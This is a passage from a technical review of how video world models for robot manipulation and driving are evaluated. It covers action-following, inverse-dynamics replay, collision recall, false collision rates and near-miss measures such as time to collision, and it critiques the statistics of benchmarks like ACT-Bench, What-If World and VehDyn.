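| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 (1) | 0.699 (5) |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 (2) | 0.630 (2) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 (3) | 0.596 (1) |
| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 (4) | 0.682 (4) |
| Wan2.2 | 0.518 (5) | 0.661 (3) |

Predict2 is the best model on one dataset and the worst on the other. Khose and colleagues think its robot-specific training helps with familiar scenes and hurts with unfamiliar ones. They may be right, but Predict2.5 is also built for robotics and came fourth on both datasets. Whatever the cause, an audit on one robot is a poor basis for choosing a model for another.

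To check whether the score matters in practice, the group adapted Predict2 and Predict2.5 to output robot actions and tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Predict2 succeeded 95.45% of the time and Predict2.5 86.70%, which matches their order on GR1 but not on AgiBot, where Predict2.5 was slightly ahead. With only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time.

### Good video and useful video

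Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested usefulness more directly. They scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality, averaged these into one number called EWMScore, and then put some of the models to work in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. They tried three jobs:

- Making training data. The model generates 25 examples of a task, and a robot policy trains on them. The score is how often the policy then succeeds.
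- Planning. The model generates a video of the task, software converts it into actions, and the simulated robot carries them out.
- Testing policies. A policy acts inside the world model, and the researchers compare its success rate there with its rate in the simulator. This job has its own problem with false successes.

A policy trained on real data adjusted a bottle in 77% of attempts and clicked a bell in 66%. Training on data from WoW, a model built for robotics, gave success rates of 45% and 71%, while training on data from TesserAct gave 1% and 35%. Planning with the models was less successful, and none exceeded 20% on the bottle or 35% on the bell.

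EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness as training data and 0.360 with success at planning. Shang and colleagues conclude that good-looking video isn't reliably useful. This is plausible, but the low success rates are better evidence for it than the last two correlations, which are each based on only six models. With six models, a 95% interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9.

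Another reason to expect a gap is that the score counts lighting and colour as heavily as the accuracy of the arm's path. Veo 3.1 had the best scores for plausible interaction (0.79) and for following instructions (0.93), but scored only 0.12 for matching the arm's recorded path, compared with 0.48 for CtrlWorld. The arm's exact path may not matter to a person watching the video, but it matters if a robot has to repeat the movement.

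### What touch can reveal

Two grasps can look the same on camera even though one is too weak to hold a bottle. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists contact, force and deformation among the things that current benchmarks specify too loosely. To help fill this gap, Jin, Shang and colleagues (2026) extend video models in *WorldArena 2.0* to predict, alongside the video, a map of how the robot's touch sensor deforms. This map can give direct evidence of contact, force and slip, even when the fingers block the camera's view.

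The group tested three extended models in simulation and compared them with ACT, a policy that also receives touch input. PSNR and SSIM measure how closely predicted touch maps match the true ones, and higher scores are better.

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | Insert HDMI plug | Lift bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 21.26 | 0.746 | 100% | 0% |
| Vidar | 13.97 | 0.278 | 70% | 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 13.36 | 0.456 | 0% | 0% |
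| ACT | – | – | 20% | 80% |

Jin and colleagues take Wan2.2's result as confirmation that better touch prediction leads to better fine manipulation. Three models are too few to establish that, and Vidar inserted the plug far more often than Genie Envisioner despite a much lower SSIM. The comparison doesn't include versions of the models without touch, so it doesn't show how much touch contributed. All three models failed to lift the bottle, which the group attributes to weak planning over longer tasks. Both measures average over whole maps, so they could miss a brief slip that makes the robot drop something.

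The second version also includes tests on a real two-armed robot, which had to pour water and wipe a table. As planners, most models succeeded in 0% to 30% of attempts. CogVideoX, which had succeeded in only 8% and 16% of attempts on the two RoboTwin tasks, reached 50% on one real task and 0% on the other. Success in one simulator correlated with success in the other, but much less with success on the real robot.

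### Turning video back into actions

To use a generated video as a plan, a robot needs the actions that would produce it. An inverse-dynamics model estimates these actions from successive frames:

$$\hat{a}_t = g(\hat{o}_t, \hat{o}_{t+1})$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ are generated frames and $\hat{a}_t$ is the estimated action. Fan and colleagues used this estimate as the basis for a test in WoW-World-Eval. Each video model generated videos of nine manipulation tasks, and an inverse-dynamics model trained only on real robot footage estimated the actions. Fan and colleagues then ran those actions on a real robot.

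WoW-wan, a version of WoW, succeeded in 40.7% of attempts, WoW-cosmos2 in 18.5%, Kling in 9.9%, Cosmos-Predict2 in 8.6% and Hailuo in 2.5%. Three other models never succeeded. Hailuo had the highest overall score on the rest of the benchmark, so this test measures something that the video scores do not. For example, Fan and colleagues instruct human raters to give a completely motionless video full marks for physics, but a robot that copies it will not complete its task.

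A failure in this test doesn't prove that the video was wrong, however, because the inverse-dynamics model may have misread it. *KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are unreliable on footage unlike their training data, which generated video often is. In a study of robot navigation, *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), an inverse-dynamics model estimated forward motion 0.35 metres less accurately from generated frames than from real ones, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of that difference came from errors in the world model's predictions. Results also depend on which inverse-dynamics model is used. In the replay tests in *TC-IDM* (2026), one failed almost completely on hard tasks where another had some success.

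This could have favoured WoW, since the inverse-dynamics model that Fan and colleagues used comes from the same earlier project. Running that model on real videos of the nine tasks would show how many failures to expect even from perfect footage.

Liu and colleagues use geometry instead of a learned model to recover the gripper's motion from the predicted video. Their software finds the gripper in each frame, estimates its depth, and fits the manufacturer's 3D model of the gripper to recover its position and orientation. A simulated robot then follows the resulting path. A gripper that vanishes or teleports tends to produce a path that no robot could follow. The method reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because it still depends on the software that finds the gripper and estimates depth, and it smooths out small jitters.

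Both methods mainly follow the gripper. If the arm moves correctly but the mug changes shape or rises before contact, the real robot may still pick up the real mug, so the video can pass. Conversely, a video that correctly predicts a dropped mug fails, because copying it doesn't complete the task. The test therefore suits videos that serve as plans, but it can't show whether a model would correctly predict the result of an action that someone else chose.

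## Whether the predicted scene follows the commanded action

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck, and a planner uses a world model to generate one future for braking and one for driving on. If the car stops in both videos, driving on looks as safe as braking, so a planner that rewards progress will choose it. Both videos could still look realistic. A model can learn this fault because human drivers nearly always brake behind a stopped truck, so it can predict the next frames well from the earlier ones without using the action. If the action has no effect, the predicted futures for all candidate actions come from the same distribution and differ only by random noise, which makes the model useless for comparing actions.

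How closely the predicted motion matches the commanded action is called action-following. Suppose that switching from one action to another would really change some result, such as the stopping distance, by $\Delta$, and that the model's videos show a change of $\hat{\Delta}$. An auditor can then test three separate claims:

- The output changes with the action: $\hat{\Delta}$ is larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same action.
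- It changes in the right direction: $\hat{\Delta}$ has the same sign as $\Delta$.
- It changes by the right amount: $\hat{\Delta}$ is close to $\Delta$.

From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres, and one that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 32. A model that predicted a difference of 2 metres instead of 18 could satisfy the first two claims but would still predict poorly whether gentle braking is enough to stop before a crossing.

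### Commanding a manoeuvre and recovering it

Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-Bench*, published an open test of action-following for driving models. It has four steps:

1. Command a manoeuvre. The group paired short front-camera clips from nuScenes with 36 template paths, which cover nine manoeuvres such as curving left, starting and stopping. They dropped a pair if the car's speed differed from the template's starting speed by more than 10 km/h, or if something ahead could interfere. This left 2,286 pairs.
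2. Generate. The model receives the last frames of the clip and the commanded path, and produces 44 new frames, or 4.4 seconds of video.
3. Recover what happened. A network called ACT-Estimator, which the group trained on real nuScenes footage, takes the generated video and estimates both the manoeuvre and the path.
4. Compare the estimates with the command.

Instruction-execution consistency (IEC) is the share of videos in which the estimated manoeuvre matches the commanded one. If $k$ of $n$ videos match,

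$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{k}{n}$$

For the path, average displacement error (ADE) is again the mean distance between two paths, here the commanded path $p$ and the recovered path $\hat{p}$. Final displacement error uses only the last point:

$$\mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

The estimator named 94% of manoeuvres correctly on real clips held back from training, and its average path error was 0.81 metres, compared with 7.52 metres for DROID-SLAM, a general program for recovering camera motion. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the group started a new clip at every frame of each recording and picked the validation clips at random, so many of them probably overlap almost completely with training clips. The estimator could also misread generated video, as inverse-dynamics models sometimes do in robotics. The group didn't train it to recognise lane shifts, because nuScenes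 has so few, so the results by manoeuvre leave out a movement that a car may need to avoid an obstacle.

Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 30.7% of its videos, and Terra, the group's own model, did so in 44.1%. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, since Terra accepts a new path at every frame and Vista accepts only one per block of 22 frames. Vista tended to straighten curves, but its average displacement error on left curves was slightly lower than Terra's (3.59 metres against 3.82). This was apparently because Terra turned but often covered the wrong distance. An auditor who looked only at path error could therefore prefer Vista on left curves, even though it steers less.

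Neither measure covers other road users. In one example, Arai and colleagues commanded the ego vehicle to stop behind a moving car, and the car in front stopped too, which they call causal misalignment. Such a clip can get a perfect score because the ego vehicle followed its command. *What-If World* describes videos with the reverse, more dangerous problem. A command for the ego vehicle to accelerate instead made the car in front speed away, which could hide a crash that the command would have caused.

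### Better-looking video, worse obedience

Oefinger and colleagues used the same estimator to compare Vista with Epona, a newer driving model that generates one frame at a time. They chose 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Before scoring generated video, they tested the estimator on real clips. Its average path error was 0.77 metres, so differences of about that size or less mean little. They also reproduced Vista's published 30.7% from the original videos.

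They added two measures. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for differences in timing by matching the points of the two paths in order while letting one point match several:

$$\mathrm{DTW} = \min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_j \rVert$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of matching the points. DTW gives little penalty to a car that pulls away half a second late. That delay is harmless on an empty road but may be dangerous in front of oncoming traffic. Success rate is the share of videos with a final displacement error below 3 metres.

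| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Content-debiased FVD (lower) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Fréchet trajectory distance (lower) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Instruction-execution consistency (higher) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average displacement error (lower) | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Dynamic time warping (lower) | 97.3 | 41.5 |
| Success rate (higher) | 8% | 28% |

Vista has the better visual scores, but Epona follows commands better on all four measures. The FVD gap is only about 5%, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred clips are far too few to measure FVD that precisely. The gap in content-debiased FVD is much larger, which makes the reversal more convincing. The difference of 0.21 in consistency is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the Vista videos came from the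 original release, while Oefinger's group generated the Epona videos through its own adapter.

Oefinger and colleagues treat a consistency of 1/8 (0.125) as chance level, which is probably too low a baseline. Each clip's starting speed roughly fits the commanded path, so a model that ignored every command and continued straight at its current speed would match most of the clips in the two constant-speed categories and score about 0.25. Vista scored 0.33, which is not far above that.

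Epona also scored well below its average in some categories. It was nearly perfect on curves and at constant speed, which make up four of the eight categories. If nearly perfect means at least 90% in each, it matched at most about 18% of clips in the other four: starting, stopping, accelerating and decelerating. Some of the misses may come from unclear boundaries between the categories. But a planner compares these manoeuvres when deciding whether to brake.

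### How far ahead the model keeps to the command

The same rollouts show how long each model stays near the commanded path. Let $\mathrm{ADE}(h)$ be the average error over the first $h$ seconds and over all clips. The admissible horizon is the longest tested time for which it stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of a US lane:

$$h^{*} = \max\{h : \mathrm{ADE}(h) \le 1.8\ \text{m}\}$$

The horizon is 1.6 seconds for Vista and 3.2 for Epona. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 22 metres within Vista's horizon and 44 within Epona's. An emergency stop from that speed, at 7 m/s², takes about two seconds, so Vista's horizon ends before the car has stopped. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds, longer than either horizon.

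The 1.8-metre limit also allows the error to exceed 1.8 metres by the end of the horizon. Oefinger and colleagues chose the limit so that the car would stay in its lane, but $\mathrm{ADE}(h)$ averages over the whole period, including the first moments, when the error is small. This average grows roughly in proportion to time, by 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona, so the error at the last moment is about twice the average. Both models are therefore about 3.4 metres from the commanded position when their horizons end. Some of that error will be along the road, which wouldn't take the car out of its lane but could determine whether it stops in time. The horizon also measures how long the prediction matches the command, not whether it matches what would really happen.

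### Changing one thing at a time

To show directly whether a different command would have produced a different video, a test needs more than one command per scene. *What-If World* uses 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same scene from nuScenes or DROID but differ in one physical detail, such as how hard the car brakes or whether the road is icy. They don't state the outcome. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether each video is plausible by itself and whether the difference between the two is physically correct. Its judgments matched human labels 82% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (84%).

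The table shows how often each model passed. The last two columns cover only 18 and 15 pairs.

| Model | Plausible motion, single videos | Right difference in outcome, all pairs | Gentle or hard braking | Normal or slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 71% | 45% | 78% | 43% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70% | 45% | 67% | 7% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74% | 32% | 50% | 13% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 59% | 26% | 39% | 20% |
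| Kling 3.0 | 66% | 21% | 11% | 20% |
| Wan2.2 | 52% | 17% | 6% | 7% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 43% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| HunyuanVideo1.5 | 64% | 11% | 6% | 20% |

The problem is clearest in HunyuanVideo. Its motion was plausible in 64% of single videos, but the two motions started alike and then diverged correctly in only 12% of pairs.

The benchmark's overall score averages four checks, one of which is whether the background matches across the pair of videos. Two identical videos would pass that check and fail the other three, for a score of 25%. Grok Imagine scores 51.7%, while the four open models average about 28%, only about three points above the score for identical videos.

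Most failures concern the first claim, that the output changes at all. Of the 2,159 pairs that failed on outcome, 59% ended in the same state and about 10% changed in the wrong direction. In one of these reversed pairs, the prompt told the ego vehicle to brake behind a yellow cab, but the gap to the cab shrank. Only 712 pairs had the right outcome, so there were about three reversed pairs for every ten correct ones. A reversed prediction is worse than none because it steers a planner towards the wrong action.

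Edits to the force or degree of an action produced the right outcome in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 14.2% for edits to surface friction. The researchers suggest that models respond to what is visible in the first frame, where friction can't be seen. This explanation doesn't fit the icy roads well, because the researchers added visible cues such as snow to starting images that conflicted with a prompt. In one pair, the generated video showed the snow, but the car braked in nearly the same distance as on the normal road. Robot videos had similar faults. In one, a gripper closed in mid-air before it reached a marker, and the marker rose anyway.

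Stating the outcome in Grok Imagine's prompts raised its outcome score only from 45% to 52%. So the model often failed to generate the right change even when the prompt described it.

Each prompt got only one video, so some pairs will have passed or failed by luck. A useful control would be to run the same prompt twice and count how often the judge finds the expected difference anyway.

### Measuring the amount

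Words like "gentle" and "hard" don't specify a stopping distance, so these pairs can't test the third claim. *VehDyn* can, because its reference videos come from two linked simulators, one that calculates the vehicle's motion and one that draws the scene. It covers all 10,080 combinations of five vehicles, four levels of road friction, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three sun angles. Any clip therefore has a partner that differs only in, say, friction, and the simulation gives the true change in braking distance.

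Software recovers the vehicle's motion from each generated video. For every pair with a meaningful true change, the direction score checks whether $\hat{\Delta}$ and $\Delta$ have the same sign, and the magnitude score is the average of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta|}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that quantity in the reference data. A trend score checks whether the results come in the right order across, for example, the four speeds. A separate grip score measures how often the acceleration stays within what the tyres could deliver, $\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$ plus a small tolerance, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity.

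| Source of video | Motion input | Direction | Magnitude | Trend | Within grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (reference) | – | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| DrivingWorld | True poses | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Epona | True poses | 0.672 | 0.528 | 0.844 | 0.394 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Caption | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.746 | 0.591 |
| Vista | True path | 0.604 | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
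| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Caption | 0.528 | 0.436 | 0.485 | 0.488 |

The simulator's own videos score 0.722 for direction because the software that recovers the motion makes mistakes. Guessing would score about 0.5, so Vista scores roughly halfway between guessing and the best measurable result, and HunyuanVideo scores close to guessing.

The magnitude score is too lenient to establish the third claim. For braking distance, $s$ is 29 metres. If a wet road adds 10 metres to the true braking distance and the model shows no change, the score is $\exp(-10/29)$, or 0.71, about the same as the average for the simulator's own videos. An auditor would learn more from the error in metres.

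Epona shows that a model can get the direction of motion right but the amount wrong. It has the best trend score of the 12 models and the second-best direction score, but its motion stays within the limits of tyre grip only 39% of the time, the lowest share of any model. Measurement error may explain part of this low share, because Epona produced only 31 frames per clip and acceleration is hard to recover from so few.

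The scores also measure different abilities, because the models received different inputs. DrivingWorld and Epona received the vehicle's true pose at each step, which already includes the longer stop on a wet road, so their scores show how faithfully they draw a motion they were given. Cosmos 3 Nano received only the first frame and a caption naming the manoeuvre, speed and road surface, so it had to predict the stop itself. Drawing a given motion faithfully is enough for a planner that sends exact paths, but a planner that sends pedal and steering commands needs a model that can predict the motion.

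*VehDyn* found that scores for visual quality were only weakly related to vehicle dynamics. It also concluded that scores for the path alone are nearly saturated, with ten of the 12 models scoring within 20% of the simulator's videos. But the path scale runs to an average error of almost 24 metres, so a model can have a large error and still score well. Vista is among the ten with an error of 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

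Here the ranking of Vista and Epona is reversed. Epona had the better FVD (599 against 772), but Vista had the lower overall path error (4.2 metres against 5.8) and the higher total score. The results also varied by manoeuvre. Epona was better at emergency braking, with an error of 0.9 metres against 2.1, but much worse at changing lanes. *VehDyn* trained both models further on its own footage, filmed from behind the vehicle, which may explain why the order changed. In both studies the model with the better FVD had the larger path error, but neither model followed commands better in both. Anyone who retrains a world model therefore needs to test its action-following again, on the manoeuvres that the planner will compare.

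## Missed and invented collisions

A planner needs a world model to predict collisions as well as follow the commanded path. If the command is to keep driving towards a stopped truck, the video should show the car hitting the truck. A model can miss a collision that would really happen, or invent one that wouldn't. Collision recall is the share of scenes ending in a real collision for which the model predicts one. The false collision rate is the share of collision-free scenes for which the model predicts a collision.

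### Why recorded drives teach safe endings

Cars that collect training data almost never crash. Nobody can safely stage large numbers of crashes on public roads, and when something dangerous happens, the driver usually brakes or swerves in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias, because nearly all the dangerous moments in the recordings end safely.

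When a car cuts in so closely that the driver behind has to brake, recordings nearly always show the driver braking, so a model trained on them has almost no examples of what happens if the driver doesn't. The model has to extrapolate to predict that case, and it is likely to predict that the gap stays open, because that is what it has seen most often. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same argument and describes the resulting predictions as "consistently safe yet inaccurate".

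### Predicting 100 real crashes

The survivorship-bias researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured the problem using 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of accident footage. In each video, the car carrying the camera crashed. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Each model generated one 25-frame video from each starting point, for a total of 400. People then labelled every video as a collision or no collision, with the models' names hidden and the clips in random order.

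The researchers tested Vista, another driving model called GEM, and their own "neutral world model". They built theirs by training Stable Video Diffusion, an existing video generator, on roughly equal amounts of nuScenes and MM-AU footage. Crash clips made up 41% of the training samples. A pedestrian covers few pixels, so an ordinary training loss mostly rewards getting the background right. In the second stage of training, the researchers therefore multiplied the error at each point by

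$$W = 1 + q\bar{A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is larger inside boxes drawn around other road users, and $q$ is 1 for frames with boxes and 0 for the rest.

The table shows recall for predictions that started half a second before impact, and false collision rates on clips without a crash. The brackets give 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Recall, 100 crash scenes | False collisions, 50 MM-AU clips | False collisions, 100 nuScenes clips |
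|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% (5–16%) | 2% (0–10%) | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% (7–20%) | 2% (0–10%) | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% (78–91%) | 8% (3–19%) | at most 1% |

Recall for Vista and GEM rose as impact approached but stayed low at all four starting points.

Low recall two seconds before impact isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers chose these scenes because they ended in a crash, so even a perfect model would seem to predict too few collisions. The starting frame may also lack evidence of the coming crash. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated scenes but had the ego vehicle act differently. In one scene, a car emerged from a side street whatever the ego vehicle did, but a world model that had seen only the earlier frames left it out.

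Half a second before impact, uncertainty is a much weaker explanation for missed collisions. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time, and braking at 7 m/s² would shorten that distance by less than a metre. Most of these crashes were probably unavoidable by then, yet Vista and GEM missed about nine in ten of them.

### How the predicted collision fails to happen

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second start into four groups:

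- **The ego vehicle deviates.** It slows, stops or otherwise leaves the path it was supposed to follow.
- **The gap stops closing.** The other vehicle moves in step with the ego vehicle, or the scene freezes or degrades.
- **The other road user deviates.** It changes speed or direction and so avoids the crash.
- **The other road user vanishes.** It fades out of the picture.

In one scene, a van crossed the ego vehicle's path and the two collided. In Vista's video the van disappeared, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stopped. In another scene, the ego vehicle ran into the car ahead. In Vista's video the two cars stayed the same distance apart, and in GEM's the car ahead accelerated away.

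Deviation by the ego vehicle was the most common failure for both models. Together with gaps that stopped closing, it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. This complicates the explanation, because leaving the commanded path is a failure of action-following, which Vista also shows on ordinary roads. Liu and colleagues found that Vista also moves the ego vehicle too little in ordinary traffic when given no path. A model that does this would miss many crashes even if it had no tendency to predict safe endings.

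### Other explanations for the gap

The path given to the models may have revealed the crash. The neutral world model takes the path as four positions, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The frames appear to be a sixth of a second apart, so in the half-second test all four positions come after the impact. The researchers estimated the positions from the crash video, so they can include the sudden stop or sideways jolt that the crash caused. A model trained on thousands of crash clips could learn that such a path means a collision. Vista and GEM received the same path but hadn't had that training. A fairer test would replace the recorded path with one that continued the car's motion from before the impact.

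The neutral world model also had an advantage because its training and test clips, though different videos, both came from MM-AU. The paper doesn't report results for a version trained without the crash clips, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from seeing crashes rather than from seeing more dashcam video.

The labels are another weak point, because the researchers graded their own model and reported no measure of agreement between labellers. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of favouritism, and a few doubtful labels could not explain a gap of 74 percentage points. But the result covers only two older baselines, Vista from 2024 and GEM from 2025, so it doesn't show how often current models miss collisions.

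### False alarms on calm roads

A model that predicted a crash in every clip would have perfect recall, so the false collision rates matter just as much. The 50 MM-AU clips are a useful check because they look like the accident footage. If the neutral world model had only learned to associate that look with crashes, it should have predicted collisions in far more than 8% of them. Its 8% is four clips and the baselines' 2% is one, so the difference could be due to chance.

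However, these clips are an easy test. The calm training clips from MM-AU came from the earliest part of each video, well before the accident, and the test clips seem to have come from the same part. We can therefore learn little from them about near misses, in which a car brakes hard and stops just in time.

The training data may even have introduced the opposite bias. Almost nothing dangerous happens in the nuScenes footage, and the danger in the MM-AU crash clips always ends in a crash, so a model trained on both could learn to predict a collision in nearly every dangerous situation. To check this, the researchers would need to test the model on near misses and report how many became crashes in the predicted video.

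### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

The researchers next used the predictions to choose between two paths. Their program generated one video for each path and scored it with a formula modelled on PDMS, the driving score that Liang and colleagues used in open loop:

$$R = S \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

where $S$ penalises predicted collisions, $T$ is a safety margin in time, $P$ is progress and $C$ is comfort. All four lie between 0 and 1. If another road user comes within half a metre after $t$ seconds of the four-second video, $S$ is $0.5t/4$, and otherwise it is 1. $T$ is the time until someone comes within one metre, divided by four seconds, or 1 if nobody does. $P$ normally rewards moving forward, but switches to rewarding slower motion if the model predicts that continuing as before would bring someone too close.

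A single missed collision can therefore distort three of the four terms. $S$ and $T$ both stay at 1, and $P$ still rewards progress. In one scene with a pedestrian dummy, continuing to drive scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 under the neutral world model's predictions. Under Vista's predictions, continuing scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the program would have driven towards the dummy.

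That scene came from six trials with a research van in Wisconsin. Someone pulled the dummy across the road on a cart while a human drove the van at low speed. The trials included snow and crossings from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers took five frames from before the dummy started to cross and five from when the driver was responding. They treated the driver's action as the correct choice.

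| Predictions from | Correctly drove on before the crossing | Correctly braked during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

A program that always drove on would score 100% and 0%, close to the result with Vista. The neutral world model's three errors all came at the last frame before the crossing, so the program braked slightly early. These paths contained no jolt from a crash, which suggests that the model doesn't depend entirely on that clue. But the 60 frames come from only six similar events, so they are weaker evidence than frames from 60 separate events.

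The other test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives that scores paths with PDMS. In each scene, one driving policy proposed a path that scored above 0.9 and another proposed a path that scored below 0.2. Choosing with Vista's predictions gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral world model's gave 0.783. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that the program picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the neutral world model, compared with 50% for random choice.

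Neither test put a model in control of a moving vehicle. The neutral world model takes about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of video, so it's far too slow to use for braking decisions.

### How many predicted collisions are real

In the dummy trials, braking was the right choice in half of the frames. Real driving is much safer than that, so even a low false collision rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $p$ of clips really ends in a collision, and a model has recall $r$ and false collision rate $f$, the share of its predicted collisions that are real is

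$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

In a million clips with one collision per 1,000, a model with 86% recall and a 1% false collision rate would predict 860 of the 1,000 real collisions and 9,990 that didn't happen. About 8% of its predicted collisions would be real. With the 8% false collision rate from the MM-AU clips, that share would fall to about 1%.

One collision per 1,000 clips is also a generous assumption, because with four-second clips it would mean a crash every 67 minutes. In ordinary traffic, a much smaller share of the alarms would be real collisions, though the share could be higher for a planner that also considers reckless paths.

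If one clip in 1,000 contains a real collision, the false collision rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the predicted collisions to be real. An auditor would need to test roughly 3,500 collision-free clips and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The 100 nuScenes clips are far too few to show this, since one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%.

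The same calculation gives the risk that remains after a model predicts no collision. If the starting risk is 0.1%, a collision-free video from a model with 86% recall lowers it to about 0.014%. With Vista's 9% recall and the same false collision rate, the risk only falls to 0.092%, so a collision-free video from Vista provides almost no evidence that an action is safe.

### Which error costs more

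An alarm that is right only 8% of the time can still be worth acting on. If hitting someone costs $M$ and braking needlessly costs $F$, braking is the better choice when the probability of a collision exceeds

$$\frac{F}{M+F}$$

At 8%, this means braking whenever a collision would be more than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary brake. A collision is easily that much worse than easing off the accelerator on an empty road, but it might not be that much worse than an emergency stop on a busy motorway, where the car behind could hit the braking car. A planner should still put recall first, but it could respond to doubtful alarms by slowing gently and save hard braking for more certain ones.

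Invented collisions are tolerable when engineers test driving software inside a world model to find dangerous cases. In the example above, engineers would watch about 13 flagged clips for every real collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, likewise concludes that many false alarms are acceptable when filtering recorded data, as long as the filter catches the critical cases.

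For estimating how often the software crashes, false alarms are much more harmful, because they obscure real differences, as a judge's false alarms do. If a new version of the software doubled the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only from about 1.1% to 1.2%.

### Measuring near misses

A yes-or-no collision label discards information about near misses. A predicted car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres gets the same label as one that never comes near anyone. Road-safety engineers have long used graded measures to avoid this problem.

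Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if they kept their present speed and direction. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972. For a car following another in the same lane,

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between them and the $v$ terms are their speeds. With a gap of 20 metres and speeds of 15 and 10 metres per second, TTC is four seconds. If the car behind isn't faster, the two aren't on a collision course and TTC has no finite value. Auditors usually record the lowest value in a clip.

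Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it:

$$\mathrm{PET} = t_{\text{arrives}} - t_{\text{leaves}}$$

If a cyclist clears a crossing point 3.0 seconds into a clip and a car reaches it at 3.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds. Unlike time to collision (TTC), PET is calculated from the road users' actual movements and doesn't assume constant speed. Neither measure indicates how severe a crash would have been, and a PET of 0.8 seconds is more worrying with a lorry at 80 km/h than with a car at walking pace.

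These measures let an auditor look for missed danger in recordings without crashes. If a real clip has a minimum TTC of 0.8 seconds and the model's prediction for the same path has a minimum of three seconds, the model has failed to predict a near miss. Near misses are also more common than crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) found about 20,000 traffic conflicts for every crash, where a conflict is a situation in which road users would risk colliding if they didn't change course or speed. At a junction with four crashes a year, collecting 100 crashes would take 25 years, and even that count would vary by about 20% through chance.

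The same agency notes that researchers still dispute how well conflicts predict crashes. A model could therefore match the near misses in a set of recordings and still get the crashes wrong.

Errors in measuring distance and speed can also make TTC unreliable. In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered vehicle positions from simulated crash videos and compared them with the true values. Their best method had errors of about 3 metres in the distance between vehicles and 4 metres per second in closing speed. If the true gap is 10 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, TTC is one second, but errors of that size could produce estimates from 0.5 to 2.2 seconds.

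### Tests of newer models

Liu and colleagues used post-encroachment time (PET) in *DriveOddsBench*, their test of eleven models on ordinary recorded drives. Vista, DrivingWorld, DriveLaW-Video and Cosmos3-Edge tended to move the ego vehicle too little and to make PET too long when following a moving vehicle, so the traffic looked safer than it was. Epona and the general-purpose model LTX-2.5 moved it too far and made PET too short. Epona's result suggests that safe recordings don't always make models too optimistic, but a model that follows too closely in ordinary traffic might still fail to predict a crash.

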